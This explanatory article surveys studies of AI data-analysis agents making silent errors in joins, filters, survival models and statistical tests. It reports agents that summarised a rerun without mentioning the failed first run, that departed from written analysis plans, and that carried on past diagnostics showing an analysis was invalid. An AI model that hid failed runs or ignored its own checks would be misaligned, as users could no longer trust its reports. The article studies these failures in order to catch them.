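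A query that filters on `country = 'United States'` returns an empty table if the column contains only "USA" and "Canada", as happened with "North" and "north" in the parcel example. If the query counts the matches, it returns 0, which is even easier to mistake for a real answer.

*From Questions to Queries to Insights* found row-selection errors in crash data, where an empty or zero result is hard to tell from a real absence of crashes. A query might return no motorcycle deaths in a county because there were none, or because the model filtered on a code that the police never enter.

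The agent can check whether a value exists by listing all the distinct values in the column. A preview of the first few rows is not enough, since "United States" could appear further down. The list may not show what codes mean, so an agent that finds only 1, 2 and 7 still needs the data dictionary to pick out motorcycles.

Agents can also produce false zeros without a filter. Shi, Liu and colleagues asked how many people appeared in both of two lists, then removed one of the files. With both files, the correct answer was 30. Qwen3.6-27B noticed that a file was missing but answered 0, treating the unknown list as empty.

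### Joins that multiply or drop rows

An inner join puts together every pair of rows, one from each table, that have the same key. If key $k$ appears in $a_k$ rows of the first table and $b_k$ rows of the second, the number of rows in the result is

$$N = \sum_k a_k b_k$$

An inner join drops every row whose key is missing from the other table and doubles every row whose key appears there twice.

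The merge of two top-five rankings in Yan and colleagues' audit is the extreme case. Matching the entries by rank would have given five rows, but the merge had no matching condition, so it paired every entry in one ranking with every entry in the other and produced 25. Twenty of those rows are wrong because they pair entries of different ranks, although each contains real names from the rankings.

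Whether an agent gets an error when it joins tables without a join condition depends on the tool. An SQL query that lists two tables without a condition returns every combination of their rows. By default, pandas raises an exception if the code gives no key and the tables share no column name. In the audited run there was no exception, and the only sign of trouble was the row count, which anyone expecting five rows would have noticed.

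In another of Yan and colleagues' examples, an inner join succeeded but silently dropped one year of data. Suppose one table has a row for each year from 2014 to 2023, and the other has a row for each of those years except 2019. An inner join keeps only the years found in both tables, so the result has nine rows instead of ten.

If the row for 2019 is missing and the agent adds up the years, the total is too low. If it computes the change from each row to the next, it subtracts the 2018 value from the 2020 value and reports two years of growth as one year's. A line chart may connect the two points, so the gap is easy to miss there too.

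Comparing row counts before and after the join can reveal the loss, but not always. If the second table lacks 2019 and has two rows for 2020, the result has 8 + 0 + 2 = 10 rows, which is the expected number. Comparing the list of years and checking for repeats catches both faults. Someone who knows the data still has to determine whether the 2019 data were never collected or are in another file.

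When two tables write the same key in different formats, an exact join can return no rows. An empty result is at least a visible sign that something is wrong. In Ma and colleagues' benchmark, the same book may be `bid_123` in one table and `bref_123` in the other, and 73% of the questions require the agent to reconcile keys of this kind.

A partial mismatch is harder to notice than a complete one. In data on government contracts, the researchers swapped lookalike characters such as 0 and O with a probability of about 0.1 per character, independently in each table. Each such character then matches across the two tables with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If an identifier has four of them, the whole identifier matches with probability 0.82⁴, or about 45%. An exact join would return a table that looks normal but is missing more than half the contracts.

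Matching rows by meaning can also cause errors. *EcoTable* reports a model that used its general knowledge to match "Google Cloud LLC" to its parent company, "Alphabet Inc". That match could be right for a report on corporate groups but wrong for a list of who to pay, and the table doesn't show which one the user needs.

Repeated rows can distort a result even without a join. Shi, Liu and colleagues added a second record for one model of range hood (a kitchen extractor), with the same barcode range but a quantity of 25 instead of 43. The correct total was 1,151 or 1,133, depending on which record was right. Claude Sonnet 5 summed the whole column and reported 1,176, which is wrong in either case. A search for repeated barcodes would have exposed the conflict, but someone would have had to check the original records to resolve it.

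### A pattern that matches the wrong number

When the value an agent needs is embedded in text, the agent usually extracts it with a regular expression, a short code that describes a pattern of characters. For example, `(19|20)\d{2}` matches "19" or "20" followed by two more digits, which looks like a reasonable description of a year.

The agent in Ma and colleagues' study that took a publication year from an ISBN used a pattern of this kind. It was looking for the decade with the highest average book rating, and it kept the smallest match for each book. Here is an invented record that works the same way as the real one:

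`Published 14 May 2004. ISBN 0193245671`

The pattern matches both 2004 and 1932, which is the second to fifth digits of the ISBN. The agent takes the smaller number, so it files a book from 2004 under the 1930s and counts its ratings towards the wrong decade.

The search finds four digits in the ISBN, so the interpreter reports no error. A range check would also miss the mistake, because 1932 is a plausible year for a book. Printing a few records next to the extracted years would help, as would asking why a modern bookshop's data contain so many books from the 1930s. Requiring the four digits to stand alone fixes this record, but hyphens in another ISBN could still isolate four digits that look like a year. Looking for the year next to the word "Published" is safer if the records use a consistent format.

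### How much documentation helps

Agents often make fewer errors in choosing a table than in using its data. *DataSpace* (2026), another benchmark for data agents, traced 136 failures by Grok 4.5. Three came from choosing the wrong source, 21 from extracting values badly or misunderstanding what they meant, and 17 from getting the form of the requested output wrong, including what each row should represent, such as a customer or an order. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026) reports a similar contrast for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 4.3% of errors due to the wrong table (such as one for another year) and 23.2% due to faulty reshaping.

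A good data dictionary can prevent many of the remaining errors only if the agent reads and applies it. Egg and colleagues tested models from early 2025 and saw agents start calculating before reading the part of the manual that defined the key terms. The agents were also better at following rules that the manual stated outright than rules they had to piece together. In *Data Analysis in the Wild*, 3.9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors came from misapplying a data dictionary it had been given.

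Ma and colleagues measured the effect of documentation by removing the database descriptions and the hints about faults in the data. Average accuracy fell from 48% to 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 57% to 55% for GPT-5.5 and from 52% to 47% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents made up for some of the loss by inspecting the tables more. The benchmark uses public data with mostly readable column names, so these small drops probably understate the value of documentation in a company whose columns have names like `flag_7`.

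Hints can even cause errors. In one case, an agent had found the right answer about some customer records, but then applied a warning about corrupted keys that was meant for other questions and replaced its answer with a wrong one.

The documentation may also be too vague to establish what a column means. *ELT-Bench-Verified* gives the example of a column described as "total amount", which could mean the total before tax, after tax or with shipping. The benchmark's reference answer is based on one of these, but the benchmark doesn't specify which. An agent that picks another gets no error message, but its answer is marked wrong. To find out which total was meant, it would have to ask someone who knows how the company records its sales.

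## Code that departs from a written analysis plan

Researchers, especially in medicine, often write a statistical analysis plan before they run anything. The plan specifies which records to include, which variables go into the model and how to report the results. An agent can write the plan or receive one from a person, but either way it has to turn the plan into code. The interpreter that runs the code has no access to the plan, so it can't report when the code departs from it.

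In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues at University College London (2026) studied this step by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 redo a published analysis of an eye disease and comparing its numbers and code with the original.

### Survival analysis, hazard ratios and concordance

The data cover 7,802 eyes that Moorfields Eye Hospital in London treated for neovascular age-related macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels damage the centre of the retina. Doctors treat the disease with repeated injections into the eye and measure vision by the number of letters a patient can read on a standard chart. The original study, *Insights from survival analyses during 12 years of anti-VEGF therapy* (Fu and colleagues, 2020), examined how long an eye takes to reach 70 letters, how long it stays there, and how long it takes to fall to 35.

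Some eyes did not reach 70 letters while the hospital was following them. If a patient stopped coming after a year, we know only that the eye would have needed more than a year. Survival analysis, a set of methods for measuring the time until an event, can use such incomplete records. One of these methods, Kaplan–Meier, estimates the share of eyes that have reached 70 letters by each point in time, and from that the median time to reach it.

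Another method, the Cox model, relates the event to predictors such as starting vision. It works with the hazard, the rate at which the event happens among eyes that haven't had it yet. For an eye with starting vision $x$, the hazard at time $t$ is

$$h(t \mid x) = h_0(t)\, e^{\beta x}$$

where $h_0(t)$ is a baseline rate and $\beta$ is the number that the software estimates. The hazard ratio compares two eyes that differ by one unit of $x$, and it equals $e^\beta$. The original study found a hazard ratio of 1.43 for every five letters of starting vision. At any given moment, then, an eye that started five letters better was reaching 70 letters at a rate 43% higher than an otherwise similar eye.

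Concordance measures how well a model ranks the eyes. Therneau and Atkinson (2024), in *Concordance*, define it as the fraction of pairs that are in the same order in the prediction and the data. Suppose eyes A, B and C reach 70 letters on days 100, 200 and 300, and a model predicts the order B, A, C. It reverses A and B but ranks both correctly against C, so its concordance is 2/3, or 0.67, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

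### The 27 runs

Wu and colleagues used Sonnet 4.6 in three modes. In Chat, an ordinary conversation, the model can't run scripts on its own. In Code, it writes and runs files on the user's computer. In Cowork, it has the most freedom and may choose its own programming language and strategy. The researchers ran each of three prompts three times in each mode, for a total of 27 runs in separate sessions.

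The first prompt asked only for research questions. The 18 questions scored well for importance (4.2 out of 5) but only 3.0 for novelty, and some needed variables that the file lacked. The other two prompts called for a full analysis:

- With the high-level prompt, the agent got definitions of the three outcomes, wrote its own plan and carried it out.
- With the detailed prompt, the agent got a plan that the researchers had drafted from the original paper's methods section.

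The agent therefore had to turn a plan into code in 18 runs. Only two of these crashed. One, a Cowork run with the detailed prompt, produced nothing and counts as non-delivery. In the other, a Chat run, the agent had planned to treat starting vision as a number, but its script treated it as a set of categories and crashed. The agent fixed the problem, reran the analysis and summarised the second run without mentioning the first, so a reader who checked the summary against the original script would have been checking the wrong code.

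### 184 missing eyes

The analysis of the first outcome should have included 5,978 eyes. In all six Chat and Code runs with the high-level prompt, it included 5,794. One of the three Cowork runs left out the same 184 eyes.

Wu and colleagues traced the loss to a strict inequality. For example, if a plan includes eyes with at least 30 days of follow-up, the code should use `days >= 30`. Using `days > 30` drops every eye with exactly 30 days. Both versions are valid code and return a large table.

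Survival times of zero are a well-known edge case. In *Using Time-Dependent Covariates in the Cox Model*, Therneau, Atkinson and Crowson (2026) describe a heart-transplant patient who died on the day of entry. The software doesn't accept an interval from day 0 to day 0, so they record the death at day 0.5 and keep the patient. A condition such as `time > 0` would also avoid the error message, but it would delete the patient. Wu and colleagues list dropped zero-time records among the silent errors they found.

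Losing 3% of the eyes hardly changed the estimates here. Five of the six Chat and Code runs still matched the reference concordance of 0.749, and their hazard ratios were right once converted to the usual scale. This makes the error harder to find, because its only sign is the count of 5,794 eyes.

The detailed prompt specified who was eligible, which mostly solved the problem. Wu and colleagues write that every completed run then had the right number of eyes, but their results table lists 5,809 for one Cowork run.

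### A variable that the plan excluded

The detailed plan also said to leave the number of injections out of the Cox model, and explained why. Injection counts are tricky because they build up during the period under study. Therneau and colleagues warn of this problem, citing an early analysis that grouped breast cancer patients by how much of their planned chemotherapy they eventually received. Higher doses appeared to protect patients, but those who died early couldn't finish their treatment, so early death caused the low doses.

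One remedy is to split each patient's record into intervals and give each interval the injection count so far, so that the model never uses information from the future. But even a running count can distort the estimate for starting vision, because the injections come after the first vision measurement and may partly depend on it.

According to Wu and colleagues, the agents built the interval structure that the plan described and then put the injection count into the model anyway. In R, the statistical language of the original analysis, such a model might look like this (the names are invented):

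`coxph(Surv(start, stop, reached_70) ~ vision + age + injections)`

The whole error is the last word. R fits the model without complaint, and the hazard ratios for starting vision came out as follows, against a reference of 1.434:

| Mode | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.260 | 1.219 | about 1.430 |
| Code | 1.264 | 1.436 | about 1.430 |
| Cowork | 1.433 | 1.261 | no result |

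In four of the eight completed runs, the apparent advantage of five extra letters shrank from 43% to between 22% and 26%. In the other four, the result was almost exactly right even though the formula departed from the plan. Comparing results with the published figure would have caught only half of these errors. The split suggests that the injection count alone doesn't explain the bias and the runs differed in other parts of the code.

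It is less clear that leaving out the injections was the better analysis. The original study's abstract lists injection number as a predictor, with a hazard ratio of 1.123, so the study must have included it in at least one model. A note to Wu and colleagues' results table also calls the count a required variable that the agents failed to treat as changing over time, which seems to conflict with the paper's main text. The finding is best read as a failure to follow an instruction. A user who asked for a variable to be left out would want to know that the agent had included it, whichever model is better.

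### Too many rows

In one Cowork run with the detailed prompt, the agent switched from R to Python and reported a concordance of 0.867, well above the reference of 0.749. It had split the eyes' records into 83,088 intervals, compared with 35,949 in the reference analysis.

Splitting a patient's data into several rows shouldn't change the result. Therneau and colleagues call it "simply a programming trick", because at each moment the Cox calculation uses only one row per patient. The result can be wrong if another part of the program treats the rows as separate patients.

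To see how this can happen, suppose the program in the earlier three-eye example stores eye C as four rows, ending on days 225, 250, 275 and 300, and compares rows as if each were an eye. A and B both reached 70 letters before any of these rows ended, and the model ranks both above C, so the program counts eight correct pairs. It can't compare C's rows with one another because the first three end without an event. The only wrong pair is still A and B. Concordance rises from 2/3 to 8/9 (0.89), although the eyes and predictions haven't changed.

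Wu and colleagues attribute the inflated value to the excess splitting and to differences between the R and Python libraries, but they don't trace the calculation in this detail. They say the inflation can't be detected from the model's output alone. Comparing the row count in the log with the expected number would have revealed it. A user who saw only the concordance would probably have taken the higher value as a sign of a better model.

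In the same run, the agent also reversed the direction of an effect. It reported that eyes with better starting vision kept good vision for a shorter time, and called this paradoxical without explaining it. An eye doctor would be suspicious of that result on reading it, but would need the code to find the cause.

### A correct number that looks small

Five of the nine runs with the high-level prompt reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 for starting vision. This looks like a serious failure because the published ratio is 1.43, an effect of 43% rather than 7.5%.

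The agents had measured vision per letter, while eye doctors usually use steps of five letters, or one line of the chart. Hazard ratios multiply, so the conversion is a fifth power:

$$e^{5\beta} = (e^{\beta})^5 = 1.075^5 \approx 1.436$$

The two results are practically the same. Multiplying 7.5% by five would give 37.5%, which is too low because each letter's increase applies on top of the previous ones. Over 20 letters, the increases compound to $1.075^{20}$, or about 4.2, so an eye that starts at 60 letters reaches 70 at roughly four times the rate of one that starts at 40.

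The calculation is correct, and the agents copied the number accurately into their summaries. But a reader can still wrongly compare 1.075 with a figure from another paper, or conclude that starting vision barely matters. Stating the unit beside the number prevents the first mistake, and reporting the effect per five letters makes the second less likely.

### Good plans with bad code

The agents chose suitable methods in all nine plans they wrote for themselves, naming the Cox model and the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Every plan also included ways to deal with complications such as patients who stop treatment, so a supervisor who read only the plans would have found little to object to.

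The two best plans led to the worst results. The most precise of the nine plans came from the Chat run that crashed. That plan specified entering vision per five letters and excluding injections. The most detailed plan, from a Cowork run, also excluded injections, but the run's code included them and returned a hazard ratio of 1.329 and a concordance of 0.668. The Cowork run with the vaguest plan used the correct 5,978 eyes and returned a hazard ratio of 1.427.

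The nine plans show that a good plan can come with bad code, but they are far too few to show that planning doesn't matter, and the detailed prompt did fix most of the eligibility errors. Wu and colleagues suggest that a language model generates prose and code through separate processes, but they didn't test this, and they also mention limits on how much text the model can handle at once. Whatever the cause, their practical advice is that someone has to compare the model formula with the plan line by line.

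### The same mistake in every run

A natural way to check an agent is to run it again. If several fresh sessions return the same number, the number seems trustworthy.

This works only if the runs make their mistakes independently. If each run independently had a 30% chance of writing the strict inequality, all six Chat and Code runs would write it less than once in a thousand tries ($0.3^6 \approx 0.0007$). But the six runs used the same model and prompt, and they tended to make the same mistakes. The three Code runs even wrote nearly identical plans with the same gaps. A majority vote over all nine runs would have chosen the wrong number of eyes by seven to two.

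The Kaplan–Meier medians agreed even more closely. The completed runs gave 2.03 to 2.04 years to reach 70 letters, 0.54 years staying there, and 8.65 to 8.66 years to fall to 35. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that agents may be dependable at this kind of estimate. The first and last figures match the 2.0 and 8.7 years in the original study's abstract, but the abstract gives 1.1 years for the time at 70 letters, about twice the agents' figure. The analyses may define that period differently, so the gap doesn't prove an error, but we can't tell from the agreement between runs which figure is right.

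Disagreement between runs is more useful. The two Cowork runs that found 5,978 eyes would have given a user who ran more than one mode a reason to check the filter.

Sonnet 4.6 didn't correct the mistake from memory either. When the researchers asked it about the original study without giving it any files, it recalled the published figure of 5,978 eyes, perhaps with help from web search, but it didn't know the dataset's column names or the original code. In the analysis runs it reported the 5,794 that its own script had produced, which suggests that it was computing its answers rather than reciting them.

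### Diagnostics and the reference analysis

The Cox model assumes that a hazard ratio stays the same over time. If better starting vision helps a lot in the first year and hardly at all by the fifth, a single ratio of 1.43 describes neither period well. None of the original runs tested this assumption, and only one mentioned it. None checked whether the predictors overlapped too much to separate their effects, although the drug and the treatment period overlapped because one of the two drugs only became available in 2013.

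The agents could run these checks when asked. In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues told them to run diagnostics and deal with any violations, and 17 of 18 runs included the checks. The paper gives this figure once for the overlap check and once for the test of constant hazard ratios.

The reference analysis was also flawed, because several important variables, including starting vision, violated its assumption of constant hazard ratios when Wu and colleagues tested it. An agent that returned exactly 1.434 would have matched the reference and repeated this flaw.

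They also criticise the original code for not accounting for links between records from the same patient. This may matter less because the dataset contains first-treated eyes, so most patients probably contribute only one eye. Therneau and colleagues also explain that splitting a patient's record into rows doesn't by itself require a correction.

The public data also differ from the original data. The original analysis used exact ages, but the released file gives age only in bands such as 60–69 to protect patients' identities, according to its documentation, eyedata's *Twelve years neovascular AMD survival data*. Wu and colleagues marked one run down partly because it found no significant effect of age, whereas the paper did, but the agent didn't have the exact ages.

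### One dataset and one model

This pilot study used one dataset and one model, Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with newer models. Each combination of mode and prompt had only three runs, so differences between the modes could easily be due to chance. The modes also differed in their tools and the software around the model. The counts therefore don't give an error rate for Sonnet 4.6, let alone for agents in general.

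The researchers read the code when a run's numbers deviated from the reference, so they could have missed mistakes that left every number unchanged. People had also cleaned the data beforehand, so the agents avoided many of the column and join problems they would meet in raw hospital records.

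## Wrong statistical tests and ignored diagnostics

In the eye-disease study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the usual checks on its survival models until the researchers asked for them, and the software still returned hazard ratios. For simpler tests, too, statistical software computes a p-value from almost any numbers, whether or not they suit the test.

An agent may pick a test that doesn't fit the data and get an ordinary-looking result. It may also run a diagnostic, which is a computed check of whether the conditions for a later analysis hold, and continue with that analysis even though the check failed.

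### Why every test returns a p-value

A test function reduces the data to one number, the test statistic, and converts it to a p-value using a distribution derived under certain assumptions, such as independent observations with normally distributed variation. The function uses that distribution whether or not the assumptions hold. Some functions print a warning in special cases, such as when every value in a column is the same, but they have no information about how the data were produced.

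Suppose an agent has ten pairs of measurements and has to say whether x and y are related:

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 5 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 30 |

The agent might use the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}}$$

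Both averages are 7.5, and the correlation is 559.5/622.5, or about 0.90, with a p-value of about 0.0004. This apparently strong evidence of a relationship depends on the last point, which contributes 22.5², or about 506, of the 559.5. Without that point, the correlation is −0.05.

The Spearman correlation uses ranks instead of values, so the 30 becomes a 10, just one step above the 9. With no ties, the formula is

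$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a point's two ranks and $n$ is the number of points. Here the squared differences add up to 126, so the correlation is 1 − 756/990, or about 0.24, with a p-value of about 0.5. Moving the last point to (300, 300) would push the Pearson correlation above 0.99 and leave the Spearman correlation unchanged.

We can check the Pearson p-value by shuffling the y values at random, which destroys any real relationship. One shuffle in ten pairs the two 30s again, and slightly more than half of those shuffles give a correlation at least as large as the original. Chance alone therefore produces such a correlation nearly 6% of the time, which is more than a hundred times the Pearson p-value of 0.0004. The two differ because the distribution used to calculate the Pearson p-value doesn't fit data with one extreme point.

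Both function calls run without errors or warnings. A scatter plot would reveal the problem immediately, but the agent has to draw one and act on what it shows.

### Choosing a test on paper

Early research on this question tested how well models choose a statistical method, without involving code. *Are Large Language Models Good Statisticians?* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2024) introduced StatQA, a benchmark of 11,623 such questions. Each question came with a description of a table, including each column's data type and whether its values were normally distributed. The model had to name the relevant columns and every suitable method, and an answer counted only if it matched the key exactly.

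GPT-4o scored 64.83%, the best result among models without special training for the task, but only when given a worked example and notes on when each method applies. Three statistics postgraduates with similar notes scored 53.45% on a smaller sample.

On StatQA, the stronger models usually recognised the kind of problem but then picked a method whose conditions the data didn't meet. The human participants more often misidentified the kind of problem. These models are now very old, and StatQA told them whether each column was normally distributed, so they didn't have to check that themselves. *StatEval* (2025), a later benchmark of statistical reasoning, covers more than 30 areas of statistics and includes proofs. A model could do well on questions like these and still never plot its data when doing an analysis.

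### P-Bench

To test the whole process, *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu et al., 2026) introduces P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks in economics, biology and medicine. Each task gives the agent a scientific question, a dataset and variable descriptions, but no method. The agent writes and runs R code, then reports its method, a p-value and whether to reject the null hypothesis at the usual 0.05 level.

In one task, the agent must determine whether phone-based therapy reduced depression among elderly people living alone in Tamil Nadu, India. The reference analysis uses 3,009 observations from 1,113 people, with a model that accounts for repeated measurements of the same person. The p-value is 0.876, so the right decision is not to reject the null hypothesis. An agent that treated all 3,009 rows as separate people would wrongly assume that measurements of the same person are independent.

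The researchers took the tasks from published papers and teaching materials at Vanderbilt University. They reran each original analysis on a clean machine, dropped those they couldn't reproduce, and took the reference p-values from the logs of the reruns. Statistically trained reviewers then checked every task.

Some datasets in P-Bench contain planted faults, including outliers, groups of related observations, and variation that is much wider in some parts of the data than in others. Naive methods give wrong answers that look certain when applied to these datasets. A task counts as hard if its data has a planted fault or if it needs a method that takes careful setting up, such as a Cox model. There are 222 hard tasks and 203 easy ones.

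P-Bench has two scores. The Raw score is the percentage of runs with the right decision. The Strict score also requires an accurate p-value. To compare p-values, the researchers convert each one to a z-score:

$$z(p) = \Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{p}{2}\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so a p-value of 0.05 becomes the familiar 1.96. If $\hat{p}$ is the agent's p-value and $p^*$ is the reference, the agent passes when its decision is right and

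$$|z(\hat{p}) - z(p^*)| < 0.5$$

Converting p-values to z-scores is useful because equal gaps between p-values can represent very different changes in evidence. A drop from 0.6 to 0.5 barely changes the evidence and moves the z-score by only 0.15. A drop from 0.1 to one in ten billion is about the same size, but it moves the z-score by nearly 5.

The results for four of the models, averaged over three runs of each task, were:

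| Model | Easy, Raw | Easy, Strict | Hard, Raw | Hard, Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

On hard tasks, GPT-5.4 made the right decision 58.3% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from a coin toss. A model can score below 50% because answers that the scoring software can't read count as wrong. GPT-5.4's p-value was close to the reference in only 30.5% of its hard runs, so nearly half of its right decisions came with an inaccurate p-value.

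Some of that gap is harmless. If the reference p-value is one in ten billion and the agent reports one in a hundred million, the z-scores differ by about 0.7 and the run fails the Strict test, even though both values support the same conclusion. Raising the permitted difference from 0.5 to 1 increases GPT-5.4's hard score from 30.5% to 38.4%, which is still low.

Repeating the analysis helps only a little. GPT-5.4 solved 39.2% of the hard tasks when a task counted as solved if any of three runs passed the Strict test. All three runs failed on about six tasks in ten, and a user wouldn't know which run to believe on the rest.

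### The outliers in the cancer data

In one P-Bench task, the agent had to find out whether the number of mutations in a tumour is related to its purity (the share of cancerous cells in the sample). A few extreme points dominated the data, as the point at (30, 30) did in the small example.

GPT-5.4 noticed the outliers but still fitted a linear regression, got a highly significant result and reported an association. A Spearman test on the same data shows no significant association, which matches the reference answer.

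The agent's code had no bug, and its exploration of the data had turned up the problem a few steps before the regression. The warning was in the log, but a user who read only the conclusion would have seen a fluent report of a false discovery.

### What training changed

Miao and colleagues also trained their own agent, Fisher-R1, to see whether practice would help. They started from the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5-Coder, both small open models, and made 8,642 practice tasks. For each task, code written by a language model simulated a dataset and ran the standard method on it to produce a p-value for grading the agent's answer.

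The models first learned from 3,851 worked analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each one, Sonnet explored the data, checked the assumptions of a candidate method, and only then chose and ran a test. The models then practised on their own, and software rewarded them after each attempt. Ninety per cent of the reward depended on the p-value, according to

$$r_p = e^{-|\min(z(\hat{p}),\,5)\; -\; \min(z(p^*),\,5)|}$$

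so an exact match earned 1 and a difference of one z-score earned about 0.37. The cap at 5 stops differences between tiny p-values from mattering. The remaining 10% of the reward was for the right decision.

The 14-billion-parameter version of Fisher-R1 improved from 51.5% to 65.8% correct decisions on hard tasks, ahead of GPT-5.4. Its Strict score on hard tasks was only 2.5 points higher than GPT-5.4's, and each model's score typically varied by over 1.5 points between runs. Unlike GPT-5.4, Fisher-R1 was also trained with nearly the same scoring rule that P-Bench uses. It still failed the Strict test in two thirds of its runs on hard tasks.

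The researchers then read one run per task for the smaller version, before and after training:

| Outcome over 425 tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the Strict test | 124 | 212 |
| Operational failure | 185 | 36 |
| Wrong choice of method | 50 | 29 |

Most of the improvement came from runs that no longer broke down. Among runs without operational failures, the model passed 124 of 240 (52%) before training and 212 of 389 (54%) after it. The trained model was probably finishing harder tasks, so this comparison slightly understates its improvement. Wrong choices of method fell from 21% of such runs to 7%, and the model passed 42 of the 55 Spearman tasks, up from 7. The trained model passed 118 tasks that the original had failed, but the total number passed rose by only 88, so it must have failed about 30 that the original had passed.

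Of the 213 runs that still failed, 78 had a badly specified model or study design, including the 29 with the wrong method. Another 65 mishandled a planted fault or some other problem with the data. The researchers found no case where the agent set up the right analysis on the right data and then got the wrong p-value from R.

Even after training, the model passed the Strict test on only 23.1% of tasks with planted faults such as outliers, compared with 57.2% of clean tasks.

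### Diagnostics that should stop an analysis

P-Bench mainly scores the end of an analysis. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do in the middle, just after a diagnostic comes back. Its 97 tasks come from industrial quality control, where published standards specify which checks must pass before each analysis. DMAIC stands for define, measure, analyse, improve and control, the five phases of a common method for improving factory processes.

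In one case, inspectors at an electronics plant accept or reject circuit boards by eye, and the plant must keep its reject rate at or below 2%. The agent has to report whether the inspectors' judgments are reliable, whether the reject rate is steady, and whether it meets the limit. The plant first tests the inspectors on boards already known to be good or bad. If they fail, it rewrites the inspection rules and tests the inspectors again.

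The agreement between the inspectors and the answer key, measured by Cohen's kappa, has to reach 0.60. Two versions of the task differ only in the data:

| | Version that should continue | Version that should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest kappa, first test | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Lowest kappa, after new rules | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Right next step | Analyse the reject rate | Fix the inspection first |

At 40 decision points, Peng and colleagues paired data on which an agent should stop with data on which it should continue. If the benchmark contained only the first kind, an agent that always stopped would look very careful.

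GPT-6 Astra handled the first version well. In the second version it computed both kappas correctly and wrote that the new rules "did not establish a reliable measurement system". But it then requested the production records, charted the reject rate, compared it with the 2% limit and ran two significance tests. The recorded rate was 1.25%, below the limit, but the inspectors had misjudged about a fifth of the calls in the second test, so the number of bad boards they accepted is unknown.

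All 13 models in the study did the same thing on this version. Each computed the failing kappa, reported it and carried on.

Across the 40 paired decision points, the models were right on 92% of the decisions to continue and 19% of the decisions to stop, which include switching to a different analysis. The 95% intervals are wide (86% to 97% and 8% to 30%) because the tasks come from only 15 industrial cases. No model got more than 25% of the stop decisions right. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each got 17%, and GPT-6 Astra got 23%.

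Agents did especially badly when they had to switch to a different analysis after finding an unstable process. A capability index measures how comfortably a factory's output fits within its permitted limits. If a machine drifts halfway through the week, a single index for the whole week describes neither half, so the standards call for finding the cause before computing the index. In 216 of 234 attempts, the agents computed a capability index after the diagnostic had shown that the process was unstable, and they followed the correct procedure in six.

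### Computed correctly, then ignored

A wrong decision after a diagnostic doesn't prove that the agent ignored it. The agent may have computed the diagnostic wrongly or never computed it. Peng and colleagues sorted the 548 wrong stop decisions by what the agent had reported:

| What the agent reported | Wrong decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A correct value that called for stopping | 201 | 37% |
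| A wrong value | 111 | 20% |
| A value that pointed to continuing | 101 | 18% |
| No diagnostic computed | 82 | 15% |
| A value missing from the record or impossible to verify | 53 | 10% |

In over a third of the errors, the agent had the correct diagnostic value and should have stopped because of it. Agents reported correct diagnostics at 272 decisions where they should have stopped, and at 201 of these (74%) they ran an analysis that the diagnostic had ruled out.

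In 174 of those 201, the diagnostic appears in the agent's log before the forbidden analysis. Even that order doesn't quite prove that the agent read the warning and went ahead, because one script can run both and return their results at the same time. But the agent could still discard the forbidden analysis when it writes the report.

The instructions may also have encouraged the agents to give an answer. In the circuit-board task, the user asks whether the reject rate has held steady and whether it meets the limit. An agent that answers these questions is doing what the user asked, even if nobody can know the answers yet.

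### Permission to stop

To test this explanation, Peng and colleagues added a paragraph to the instructions, telling the agent that a project that ends at a failed check is complete and that continuing past the check earns nothing. The paragraph didn't name any check or threshold.

With this paragraph, GPT-6 Astra's share of correct stop decisions rose from 23% to 79%. Its share of correct decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%, because it also stopped in some places where it should have continued. (These figures include decisions outside the 40 pairs.) Claude Fable 5.1's share of correct stop decisions rose from 17% to 44%, with no drop in its correct decisions to continue. DeepSeek-v4-pro still made only 23% of stop decisions correctly, and 12 of the 13 models remained below 50% on this measure.

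The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-v4-pro on 32 paired tasks, with three attempts at each. They also tried a version that stated the field's rules, for example that a process must be stable before anyone estimates its capability, but didn't mention that stopping was acceptable. Another version added automatic replies on whether each check passed, based on the values the agent had declared.

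| Instructions | Astra, right to stop | Astra, right to continue | DeepSeek, right to stop | DeepSeek, right to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21% | 81% | 19% | 78% |
| Permission to stop | 70% | 70% | 19% | 79% |
| Same permission, reworded | 70% | 73% | 28% | 82% |
| Rules only | 33% | 40% | 44% | 77% |
| Rules and automatic replies | 47% | 50% | 49% | 81% |

The effect of an added instruction depends on the model. Permission helped GPT-6 Astra a lot but DeepSeek hardly at all. The rules helped DeepSeek with almost no downside, but they made GPT-6 Astra much worse at continuing when it should. Anyone who adds such an instruction needs to test it on data that pass the checks as well as on data that fail.

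### What ended up in the reports

The 19% figure is harsh in that it counts a forbidden computation as an error even if the agent never used the result. Many quality managers would be content with GPT-6 Astra's report on the circuit boards, which opened by telling the plant not to certify its reject rate and described the later figures as provisional.

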